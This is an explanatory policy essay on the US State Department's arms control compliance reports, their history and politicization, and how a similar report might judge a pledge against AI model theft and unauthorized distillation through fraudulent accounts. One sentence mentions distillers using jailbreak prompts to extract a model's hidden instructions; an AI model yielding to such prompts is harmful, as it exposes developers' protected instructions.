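# Periodic public compliance reports as a model for monitoring commitments not to steal AI technology

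## What is an arms control compliance report, and what would one on AI theft track?

The Compliance Report is the US State Department's yearly account to Congress of whether the United States and other countries keep their arms control agreements and commitments. These range from treaties that ban biological weapons or cap nuclear tests to looser promises, such as giving notice of large military exercises. The core of the report is a set of findings, each a formal judgment of one country's compliance with one agreement or commitment. Congress also receives a classified annex with evidence and some findings that the public version leaves out. The findings are the US government's opinion, and no court or international body has to agree with them.

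A similar report might one day track compliance with a no-theft commitment, a state's promise not to steal another country's AI technology or knowingly support its theft. But no state appears to have made this promise yet, and lawyers and officials disagree about what counts as stealing an AI model.

### The report of January 1984

Growing suspicion of Soviet cheating led President Reagan to set up a committee under his national security adviser to review the evidence, and Congress's arms control authorization for fiscal 1984 required him to report on Soviet compliance. Reagan sent the first report in the series on January 23, 1984. The Reagan Library (1984) publishes his covering message and a fact sheet with findings on seven issues.

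For each issue, the fact sheet gives the same items in the same order: the legal status of the agreement, the obligation, the question under study and the finding. One entry, for example, covers a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, allowed large early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. It allowed large radars anywhere for tracking objects in space or checking compliance with arms control agreements. The question was therefore which kind of radar the Soviets were building. Reagan's officials concluded from the radar's location, orientation and capability that it was "almost certainly" a violation.

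The compliance reports described some Soviet conduct as a clear violation and other conduct as a "probable" or "likely" one. Several entries described the evidence as ambiguous.

The reports also kept legal obligations apart from political commitments, which matters for AI because a state can make a political promise without a treaty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a political document, so when the Soviets gave inadequate notice of a 1981 exercise called Zapad-81, the United States found that they had violated a political commitment. The United States signed SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range missiles, but never ratified it. Until 1981, international law still obliged both countries not to defeat the treaty's purpose. After Washington announced that it would not ratify, only a mutual political commitment remained. Soviet engineers were encrypting the radio signals from missile tests,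 which made verification harder. The United States considered this a breach of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards.

### Detecting, judging and announcing

A published finding requires three separate tasks. Someone has to detect what the other country did, and someone has to judge that conduct against the wording of a promise. A government then has to decide whether to announce the result.

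The 1984 cases were hard for different reasons. The nuclear testing rule banned underground explosions above 150 kilotons, with an agreed allowance for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Breaches were hard to detect because the Americans could not measure the yield of a distant explosion precisely, so they called a violation only "likely". The difficulty at Krasnoyarsk was judging the radar's purpose, which determined whether the treaty permitted it.

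Even precise rules did not always prevent disputes. SALT II let each side test one new type of light intercontinental missile, and it defined "new" using a 5 percent threshold for differences in features such as length and launch-weight. The Soviets said that their SS-X-25 was not a new type. The Reagan administration found a probable violation, and added that even if the Soviets were right, the missile would break another rule, on warhead weight.

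The public announcement came only after American diplomats had raised all seven matters with the Soviets in private and judged the answers unsatisfactory. They had raised some of them through the Standing Consultative Commission, the two countries' forum for such complaints. A government can also keep its conclusion private, perhaps to protect an intelligence source or a negotiation. Or it can make a public accusation without comparing the conduct to any promise, as most American complaints about AI theft have done so far.

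### What a report on AI theft would cover

The clearest case of AI theft is breaking into a developer's systems and copying a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

An employee or contractor with legitimate access can also steal weights, source code or knowledge of how the company trains its models. There may be no break-in to detect, so the evidence is more likely to come from the employer's records or a criminal investigation.

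Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and an outsider can do this without authorization and without taking the weights. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term first described a large "teacher" model and a small "student", with the student usually learning the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible answer. Developers now use the word more loosely. It can mean sending prompts to a strong model, collecting the answers (and the reasoning, where it is visible) and training on the pairs, or using the strong model to grade a weaker one during training.

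Much of this distillation is ordinary business. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do it to one another. The American complaint is about scale and deceit. According to Sokhansanj, the developer Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation also leaves written evidence. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found Chinese entities using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

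Whatever the method, a finding about a state also needs attribution, which means evidence of who carried out the theft and whether a government ordered or supported it. Attribution is a gap in the distillation cases, where the accused are companies. When three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026, they added that the campaigns probably had "Chinese government awareness" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A promise not to support theft would not obviously cover awareness, which is less than support.

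### Is distillation theft?

American officials often speak as if distillation were theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American companies' most advanced AI. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April has "AI Model Theft" in its title. Yet Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, so the White House accepts the technique but objects to one way of using it.

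Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation because it is hard to identify what property the distiller has taken. Copyright could protect a model's software code, but distillation does not copy the code, and under US law an AI system cannot be the author of its answers. Patents also fit badly, because training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method. The remaining option is trade secret law, which protects a secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it, and the developer sells the model's outputs to anyone with an account. A distiller usually does break the developer's terms of service, but Sokhansanj points out that the word "theft" would have no limit if it covered every such breach.

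The best argument for the other side also rests on trade secrets. Someone who coordinates thousands of false accounts can learn far more about a model than any ordinary customer could, and may use "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a model's restrictions, to extract hidden instructions. There is some precedent in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim go ahead against a defendant accused of scraping insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. Each quote was public, but the defendant had allegedly acquired enough of the private database behind them to threaten its owner's business.

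Sokhansanj answers that the case also involved alleged copying of code, and that someone distilling a model on a mass scale still receives only the kind of output a legitimate user could get. Sokhansanj concedes that things would be different if distillers obtained full private chains of reasoning or the probabilities behind each word, but saw no evidence of this as of July 2026. Another lawsuit treated jailbreaking as trade secret theft, but it settled before the court reached that question.

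The accusers have a stronger case under computer crime law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorized access to computers. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act, but using a false identity to get back in after the developer has cut off access might be. On this view, the offence is the fraud used to reach the model, and the training that follows is a separate matter.

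This seems a persuasive reading of current US law, but statutes only determine what a prosecutor can charge. Two governments writing a pledge can forbid whatever they agree to forbid, and their wording would determine what a later report could count as a violation. A promise not to steal trade secrets would cover stolen weights and most insider cases, but probably not distillation. A promise not to use false accounts or evade access bans would cover the conduct that Anthropic described. A ban on distillation without the owner's permission would cover more, and would need a threshold like SALT II's 5 percent rule to separate a campaign from routine practice. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Sokhansanj suspects that DeepSeek's activity was closer to what every AI company does.

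A broad ban would also bind American companies. In July, days after Washington threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (quoted in CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Whether or not the ministry can prove it, Chinese negotiators would probably ask for the same rule to apply to both sides.

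### Has any state promised not to steal AI technology?

No state appears to have promised specifically not to steal AI technology. The closest commitment is the 2015 US-China pledge against cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, which does not mention AI and would not cover insiders who steal without using a network. The 2026 meetings between President Trump and President Xi Jinping were the obvious opportunity for a newer promise.

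Trump and Xi met first in Beijing in May. The Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI afterwards, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. The dispute over distillation stayed unresolved. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, he said that he had, that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too". By July the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI safety but had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

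The United States and China first agreed on a text in September. According to a briefing by an official at China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade talks and held a first round. The next round was due by the end of November. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh item is the AI dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a communication channel for AI incidents. Nothing on the list concerns theft or distillation.

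The White House announced the same two steps but used its preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the White House left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. George Chen, a consultant whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thought later meetings might discuss distillation once the two sides trusted each other more.

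The November meeting in Shenzhen did not get that far. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced something closer to a promise, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In a single interview, he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only a "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.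 Neither account mentions a pledge on theft. An official judging compliance with the military agreement would first have to establish what the two sides had agreed.

As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for incidents and, on Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. If an American official wrote up the distillation campaigns in the form that Reagan's staff used in 1984, the official could easily state the question under study and take some of the evidence from Anthropic's account records. But the official would have nothing to enter under legal status or obligation, because China has not yet made a commitment not to steal AI technology. US statutes could not fill the gap, since they are not promises by China, and no treaty generally forbids states to spy on one another. The official could still describe what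 the companies did, name them and say how confident the agencies were, but could not report that China had broken a commitment.

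## How does the State Department reach and word its findings?

State Department staff start with the text of a country's commitment, gather evidence of what the country did, compare the two, and choose a grade. Other departments comment on the draft, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree to it. Officials then divide the result between a public report and classified annexes. Congress set the report's deadline and much of its content in section 2593a of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

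The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). It came out in April 2025 and covers calendar year 2024, so some of the conduct assessed in it was 15 months old by then.

### From the obligation to the draft

What staff have to look for depends on the exact wording of an obligation, which the department interprets under international law. The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness in Europe and Central Asia, requires each government to send the others data on its armed forces by December 15 every year. Uzbekistan last did so in February 2003, so staff needed little more than the missing data to make a finding against it. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to apply because it bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that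 have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory can study the same toxin to make a treatment or a weapon, so staff have to judge the purpose of the work as well as the conduct.

The U.S. Department of State relies on intelligence agencies and its dealings with other governments for its facts. It also uses open sources, the inspections and data exchanges that some agreements provide for, and whatever the accused country offers in its defence. In Iran, for example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found man-made uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, two sites that Iran had not declared. Iran replied that there had been no nuclear activity or storage at Turquzabad. The department reported both accounts and accepted the IAEA's view that Iran had not explained the particles. For North Korea, it used state media photographs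 of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant. For Kyrgyzstan, it used press releases in which a Russian-led military alliance named exercises that the Kyrgyz government had never announced to its Vienna Document partners.

The department tries to settle its concerns through diplomacy "whenever possible", as it did in 1984, but it held no talks with Russia or Iran about biological weapons in 2024.

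The department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work on the 2025 edition. The law requires the Secretary of State to obtain the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy (whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories) and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but does not need their agreement.

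A 1998 law that took effect the following April first required the head of intelligence to concur in the report. Until then, a separate body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, prepared the report and only had to consult the head of intelligence, along with several other officials. The change made it harder for the report's drafters to claim more than the intelligence supports. But the U.S. Code does not specify what happens if the head of intelligence refuses to concur.

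The process takes time because the report is formally the President's and gives the whole government's view, so it has to go through what Arms Control Today's *Compliance Report Delays Continue* called an "extensive interagency clearance process". The procedure stayed the same after a change of president. The U.S. Department of State (2024) described it under Joe Biden in the same words the department used a year later under Donald Trump.

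Officials must also decide what to make public. The law requires an unclassified report, with classified annexes "as appropriate", and a detailed summary of the relevant intelligence, which may appear only in the annexes. A country's absence from the public report therefore doesn't show that it complied.

Which findings are public and which are classified can change from year to year. In 2018 the public chapter on biological weapons covered only Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. The 2019 edition, which set off a dispute over politicization, added entries on other countries. The department states that it has addressed Iran's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention every year since 1993, so its 2018 assessment of Iran was presumably classified.

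### The rules that Congress added

Several clauses of the law look like responses to ways an administration could avoid giving Congress bad news. The simplest way is to deliver the report late. It is due by April 15 (January 31 until 2002), but administrations have often missed the deadline. George W. Bush's administration produced only two editions in eight years, as Arms Control Today reported. The first, on events in 2001, came out in June 2003, and the second, on 2002 and 2003, in August 2005. Under Barack Obama, the department issued the 2013 edition on July 12, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the 2013 Arms Control Compliance Report* (2013), and the 2014 edition also came out in July.

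Under a 2015 law, if the President misses the April 15 deadline for the report, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment of other countries' conduct by June 15. An administration can no longer keep an awkward finding from Congress just by delaying the report. The State Department also has a reason to finish on time, because the Director can write the substitute without the department's help or agreement.

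The fallback may have a gap, because the law does not specify whether sending a summary on time would release the Director from writing a substitute. The law does require "detailed" assessments, which a summary hardly provides. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, described an executive summary that the department released in mid-April 2020, ahead of the delayed full report.

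An administration could also publish the report on time but omit compliance issues. The law already required a description of each "significant issue" with another country, and in 1999 Congress added a duty to identify "each and every question that exists" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Officials can no longer omit a matter by calling it minor, but they can still classify it.

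The same amendment requires each report to keep discussing a significant issue until the government has resolved it and explained the resolution in detail to the relevant committees of Congress. This stops an administration from quietly dropping an inconvenient complaint. For example, the U.S. Department of State found no new problems with Belarus's conduct under the Vienna Document in 2024, but it still listed Belarus's failures to give proper notice, invite observers and consult its neighbours in good faith in 2022, when Russian forces gathered in Belarus to attack Ukraine.

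Outsiders cannot always tell whether the department follows this rule. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) lists an entry on China's missile commitments in its table of contents. The 2024 and 2025 editions list no such entry, and the 2025 chapter on missiles does not mention China. The two governments may have settled the matter, or the department may have moved the entry to an annex. The law requires an explanation to Congress but not to the public.

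Another clause, from 1994, addresses accusations that an administration repeats every year without acting on them. If the President reports in two consecutive editions that a country is not fully complying with its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States, the second edition must assess what actions are "necessary to compensate for such violations". The clause does not cover political commitments, and it requires only an assessment, not action. In the 2025 edition, for example, the State Department finds that Syria "remains in violation" of its duty to accept nuclear safeguards. The public entry describes diplomacy and inspections but no compensating steps, though the annexes may discuss some.

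### Violations, concerns and "probable violations"

The 2025 edition uses two main grades. A violation is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding obligation. The equivalent for a political commitment is non-adherence. A concern means the government has reason to believe a country may have violated a commitment, but has not made a determination because the facts or the law are in doubt. In some entries, the department instead writes that the evidence does not support finding a violation, or that it has too little information to decide.

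Each grade applies to a particular obligation, so one country can receive several. Making a nuclear weapon would have violated Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the U.S. Department of State judged that Iran did not make one in 2024. But the department found that Iran violated Article III, which covers safeguards, by not fully cooperating with the IAEA's investigations and by withholding design information about new nuclear facilities.

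Reagan's officials used a longer scale, with "probable" and "likely" violations below definite ones. They also reported compliance. In his February 1985 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were complying with the rules on reusing dismantled missile sites and converting old submarines.

The longer scale gave readers a rough idea of how sure the government was. Today's officials would have to choose between finding a violation and recording a concern, and a concern can rest on anything from strong evidence to thin suspicion. The grade also combines doubt about the facts, as with the Soviet test yields, and doubt about what a rule means, as with the SS-X-25 missile. The modern scale's advantage is that a finding of violation is a definite accusation, unlike a "probable violation".

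The report still uses words of probability, but mostly when describing the facts. For instance, the 2025 edition describes China as "probably" capable of using public AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications.

The department now uses "violation" only for binding agreements, though Reagan applied the word to the Soviet breach of the Helsinki Final Act, which was a political promise. If China broke a political promise not to steal AI technology, the department would call this "non-adherence". If American officials could show that a Chinese company had copied a model's weights, but not that the state had ordered or supported the theft, they would more likely record a "concern".

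The department also excludes findings that relate only to possible future breaches, which seems to be a change from earlier practice. Reagan's 1985 message included concern about Soviet "preparations" for a banned nationwide missile defence. That concern might not qualify today unless the preparations themselves broke the treaty. In a 2005 speech, published by Scoop as *Statement on Compliance with Nonproliferation, Arms Control, and Disarmament Agreements*, an American official still described the report as a warning of "potentially emerging violations".

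Iran's uranium stockpile illustrates the exclusion. The IAEA estimated that by October 2024 Iran had 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and the department saw no credible peaceful purpose for it. But producing enriched uranium does not in itself break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the department described the stockpile at length without being able to call it a violation.

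### Russia, China and Burma side by side

Each full country entry in the 2025 edition has the same four parts: the finding, the conduct that raised concern, an analysis of whether that conduct met the obligation, and efforts to resolve the matter, including next steps. Parts of this layout go back decades. According to Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), the early reports set out each issue, the harm to American security and the attempts to resolve it. By the time of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997), the law required a section on planned next steps. The law still requires an assessment of any damage to American security, but the public entries no longer have a heading for it.

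The three entries below received different grades.

| Part of the entry | Russia: biological weapons | China: biological weapons | Burma: nuclear obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Russia has an offensive weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the convention | Toxin research raises concerns under Article I; too little information to decide whether China eliminated its old programme, as Article II requires | The evidence does not support a violation in 2024; concern remains about secrecy over past nuclear work |
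| Conduct | Russia inherited the Soviet programme, is modernizing its facilities and reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research | China had a programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and never disclosed it; Chinese organizations do military research on marine toxins | No new concerns |
| Analysis | Russia has neither destroyed what it inherited nor turned it to peaceful use | Military medical institutions did toxin research with possible weapons uses in 2024; nothing shows that China got rid of the old programme | No new analysis |
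| Next steps | No talks in 2024; sanctions and continued monitoring | The United States raised China's interest in toxins at a chemical weapons meeting; continued monitoring | Little contact since the 2021 coup; calls for stronger inspection agreements and plans for working with a future civilian government |

Article II requires states to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. The United States says that Russia and China both had weapons programmes and that neither has shown what became of them. Yet the U.S. Department of State finds that Russia broke the article, while it cannot tell whether China did. One difference is that President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, while China has never disclosed one. More importantly, the United States believes that Russia's programme is still running but does not claim that China's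 is.

The public evidence about Russia's present programme is thin. The department points to renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It also cites Russia's incomplete declarations and a law against revealing information about the Soviet programme. These are good reasons for suspicion, but a government could renovate such an institute for defensive research. The department cites no source for its central claim, that the Soviet programme "has continued and evolved", so the best evidence is presumably in a classified annex.

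The Iranian nuclear entry is much easier to check because it is based on dated IAEA reports. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could produce similar reports. A commitment not to steal AI technology would also lack an inspectorate unless the governments that made the commitment created one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* accused the department of offering little evidence in its 2020 report. The official who spoke in 2005 argued that the public version gave the evidence and reasoning in as much detail as an unclassified document could. Both can be right, because the department may publish all it safely can and still leave outsiders unable to check a finding.

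Some weaknesses come from unclear wording rather than secrecy. In the entry on China, the finding refers to toxin work that China "previously engaged in", but the analysis describes such research as taking place in 2024. Readers cannot tell whether the department is worried about China's past conduct, its recent conduct or both.

Burma's entry appears to exist mainly because the department must repeat unresolved issues. The department refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details of its concerns. More than a decade later, it has neither accused Burma of a violation nor cleared it. The entry does identify a way forward. The United States wants Burma to bring inspection agreements into force, and the cooperation they require could help settle the old questions.

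### How the United States grades itself

The law also requires an assessment of American conduct, which opens the 2025 edition. The department concluded that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024. The hardest case was New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending participation, and stopped exchanging data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data and treaty notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

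The department treats the Russian steps as violations and the American ones as lawful countermeasures. It argues that the United States gave notice, responded proportionately and could reverse its measures if Russia returned to compliance. This is a serious legal argument, because international law allows some otherwise unlawful responses to another state's breach. But the argument depends on the finding that Russia broke the treaty first, and the United States made that finding itself.

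The U.S. Code also sets a narrower test for American conduct than for other countries' conduct. When Congress extended the report to political "commitments" in 1999, it changed the paragraph on other nations but not the one on the United States. So the 2025 edition grades Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan under the Vienna Document but has no entry for the United States under that document. If Congress simply added a political pledge against AI theft to the current law, the State Department would have to assess whether China kept the pledge, but not whether the United States did.

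Congress asked for a list of any substantive questions raised in the preceding year about American compliance, along with any corrective action. The public text for 2024 lists no specific questions. It says only that when other countries have formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States has reviewed the matter to confirm that it was complying.

### The 2026 edition

The next report was due on April 15, 2026. Searches up to early December found no 2026 edition, although the administration may have sent one to Congress without publicizing it. If the President missed the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence was required to send Congress a substitute report by June 15.

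The department has reorganized its arms control offices since the 2025 edition. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees them, described the changes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March. By June, Christopher Yeaw was leading a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026). The reorganization might have delayed the report, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

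The new edition would have assessed compliance in 2025. New START was in force throughout that year and expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The new edition would also have needed to address China's nuclear testing. The 2025 edition identified no new issues with China's testing moratorium, but in February 2026 two senior State Department officials alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test, according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The officials made the allegation in speeches, which do not need the concurrence that the law requires for the Compliance Report.

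## How has politics shaped the reports?

Politicization means changing what the Compliance Report says, omits or stresses to serve a policy rather than reflect the evidence. Critics have accused both Republican and Democratic administrations of it since the 1980s. The charge is hard to prove because the evidence that would settle it is often in the classified annex, and because an official who wants to help a policy can write much the same text as one who is only cautious or rushed.

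### Missing editions

An administration can avoid an awkward finding by publishing nothing. According to a footnote in the U.S. Department of State's 2011 edition, George W. Bush's administration published editions in 2003 and 2005, and the next, covering 2004 through 2008, did not come out until 2010. Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books*, an article by a former State Department official, misdates the first Bush edition to 2001. It also says Barack Obama's administration published a report every year, but that administration published none in 2009.

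Bush's officials did not seem to want to hide other countries' violations. John Bolton, then the under secretary for arms control, told a UN conference in 2002 that insisting on compliance was a priority. Officials blamed the gaps partly on their more ambitious plans for the report. According to Arms Control Today, the bureau that drafted it began writing it at three levels of classification and giving each country's full history instead of an update. The 2005 edition ran to 108 pages, according to AFP's *Global Arms Control System Has Mixed Success* (2005). The bureau was also small and busy verifying Libya's disarmament.

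Politics affected the reports when other agencies had to clear the drafts. A former National Security Council official told Arms Control Today that the intelligence agencies "did whatever possible to make life difficult" for the bureau. Another former official said that parts of the government were using the missing report to argue for reducing the bureau's influence. Christopher Ford, formerly the bureau's second-ranking official, gave a similar account in the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report*. After the invasion of Iraq, agencies fought over the wording because a finding about weapons of mass destruction might help to start a war. Ford's colleagues circulated a long draft late in Bush's presidency, but it stalled because the officials who had to approve it knew that Bush was leaving. Obama's officials published a modified version in July 2010.

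Ford had helped to run the bureau he was defending, but the other accounts also describe officials blocking one another rather than a president suppressing bad news. Whatever the cause, no new edition appeared for five years. After Bush left office, Senator Jon Kyl was still citing complaints about Russia from the 2005 edition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Congress did little about the gap in reports while it lasted. A former Senate staff member recalled no "special angst" about it. Just Security adds that Republicans in Congress were generally quiet about Bush's missing editions but berated Obama's officials for late ones. Senators had more leverage in 2010, when Obama needed a two-thirds majority to ratify New START. Republicans asked for the compliance report before they would vote, and it arrived that July, according to the Arms Control Association's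 *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*.

### Silence about a Russian missile

The U.S. Department of State can also publish a report on time but leave something out. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the 2011 edition, the department wrote that no issues had come up since the treaty's commission last met in October 2003.

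Obama administration officials briefed Congress on their concerns about a Russian cruise missile late that same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2015). They raised them with Russia in May 2013 and first published a finding of violation in July 2014. The public editions of 2012 and 2013 contained no hint of these concerns.

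Some readers took the report's silence about the INF Treaty as good news. In 2013 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment accusing Russia of "active noncompliance" with its nuclear obligations. The Arms Control Association replied that July that the new edition offered "no obvious basis" for the charge, since it raised no concern about the treaty. But American diplomats had confronted Russia about its compliance with the treaty two months earlier.

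The administration had reasons to wait. The 2013 edition covered 2012, so the May talks fell outside its period. The violation was also hard to establish. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) summarizes a 2018 briefing in which Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained why. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Analysts had to combine evidence from both kinds of test to identify the missile as banned.

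That explains why officials did not find a violation in 2012, but not why they did not at least publish a concern. They may have recorded one in the annex to protect intelligence or to keep the diplomacy private. If so, keeping it secret misled people who relied on the public edition.

### Were Obama's editions too lenient?

Spring and Dodge (2012), analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused Obama's State Department of avoiding hard judgments. Their paper, *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition of the government's report "an exercise in ambiguity" and treated the 2005 edition, about three times as long, as the proper standard. They complained that the department reached few firm conclusions and called Russia's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention "unclear" without raising the issue with Moscow. They also noticed that the report did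 not discuss the INF Treaty, although the missile they suspected of violating it, the R-500, was not the one the United States later named.

The changing finding on Russian biological weapons is a better place to look for leniency than the reports' length, because much of the long 2005 edition was background. In 2005 the department found that Russia maintained an offensive programme in violation of the convention. In 2012 and 2013 it said it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations, and by 2025 it was again finding a violation. Either the evidence weakened and then recovered, or different administrations demanded different amounts of proof. The public texts do not give outsiders enough information to tell which.

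The reports' cautious wording also had legitimate causes. The Arms Control Association thought tentative wording unsurprising for a convention with no means of verification. Spring and Dodge themselves suggested that the United States might lack the satellites, sensors and intelligence staff to draw firmer conclusions, in which case the vagueness would result from limited resources rather than policy.

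Their second paper, *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance* (Spring and Dodge 2012), accused the department of covering up an American failure. The United States had promised to destroy its chemical weapons by April 2012 and missed the deadline. The accusation was premature, because the 2012 edition covered 2011, before the deadline. But it fits the next edition, which covered 2012 and in which the department wrote only that the United States "continues to work towards meeting" its obligations. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaties that Heritage distrusted, also remarked on the artful wording.

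Ford also complained about the 2010 edition's section on nuclear testing, arguing in the Hudson Institute essay that the administration wanted to reassure senators whose votes it needed for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The section was the reports' first on the nuclear powers' promises not to test, and it was one paragraph long. It reported "no indications" of a breach but said that no country had publicly defined what its promise covered. A year earlier, some members of a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy had written that Russia was "apparently" conducting very small tests and that China was "possibly" doing so.

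The motive is plausible, but the case for it is circumstantial. The commissioners published no evidence for their claim, and a drafter who doubted it could have written the same paragraph honestly. Ford's better point is that finding no sign of a breach means very little if nobody knows what the promise forbids.

Heritage continued to criticize the State Department's handling of Russia's INF Treaty violation even after the department named it. *State Department Is Misleading Americans About Russia's Treaty Violations* (Dodge, 2015) objected that the department discussed the violation only briefly and left out other known breaches.

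### Cuba and the printed disagreement

The opposite risk is that policymakers publish an accusation their own analysts do not support. In May 2002 Bolton said in a speech that the United States believed Cuba had at least a limited offensive biological weapons effort. When the Senate considered him for ambassador to the United Nations three years later, one of the most contentious questions was whether the intelligence had supported that claim.

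The 2005 Compliance Report came out weeks after Bush appointed Bolton without a Senate vote. It repeated that policymakers believed Cuba had "at least a limited offensive" research effort. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*, the department also reported that the intelligence agencies "unanimously held that it was unclear" whether Cuba had such a programme or had ever had one.

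The law already required the head of intelligence to concur in the report, which may be why the disagreement appeared in print. The policymakers still published their belief, but readers could see that no intelligence agency shared it. By 2011 the U.S. Department of State was writing that available information "did not indicate" any banned activity in Cuba. The department did not explain in the public entry what had happened to the earlier belief.

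A similar practice would suit a report on AI theft, where analysts might agree that a company stole a model but disagree about whether its government was involved.

### The 2019 edition

The best-documented dispute, over the assessment of Iran, began on April 16, 2019, when the State Department posted that year's public edition on its website and then took it down. The text reappeared the next day without explanation. Landay and Mohammed (2019), in *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report*, cited five people who said intelligence agencies and some State Department officials thought the document slanted that assessment. Donald Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran the year before, and his administration had designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organization the day before the posting.

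The new edition was nearly three-quarters shorter than the last, at 12 pages, down from about 45. Landay and Mohammed reported these figures, and the edition's own contents list ends at page 12. Just Security counted 16 pages, down from 49, probably because it included the cover and contents pages.

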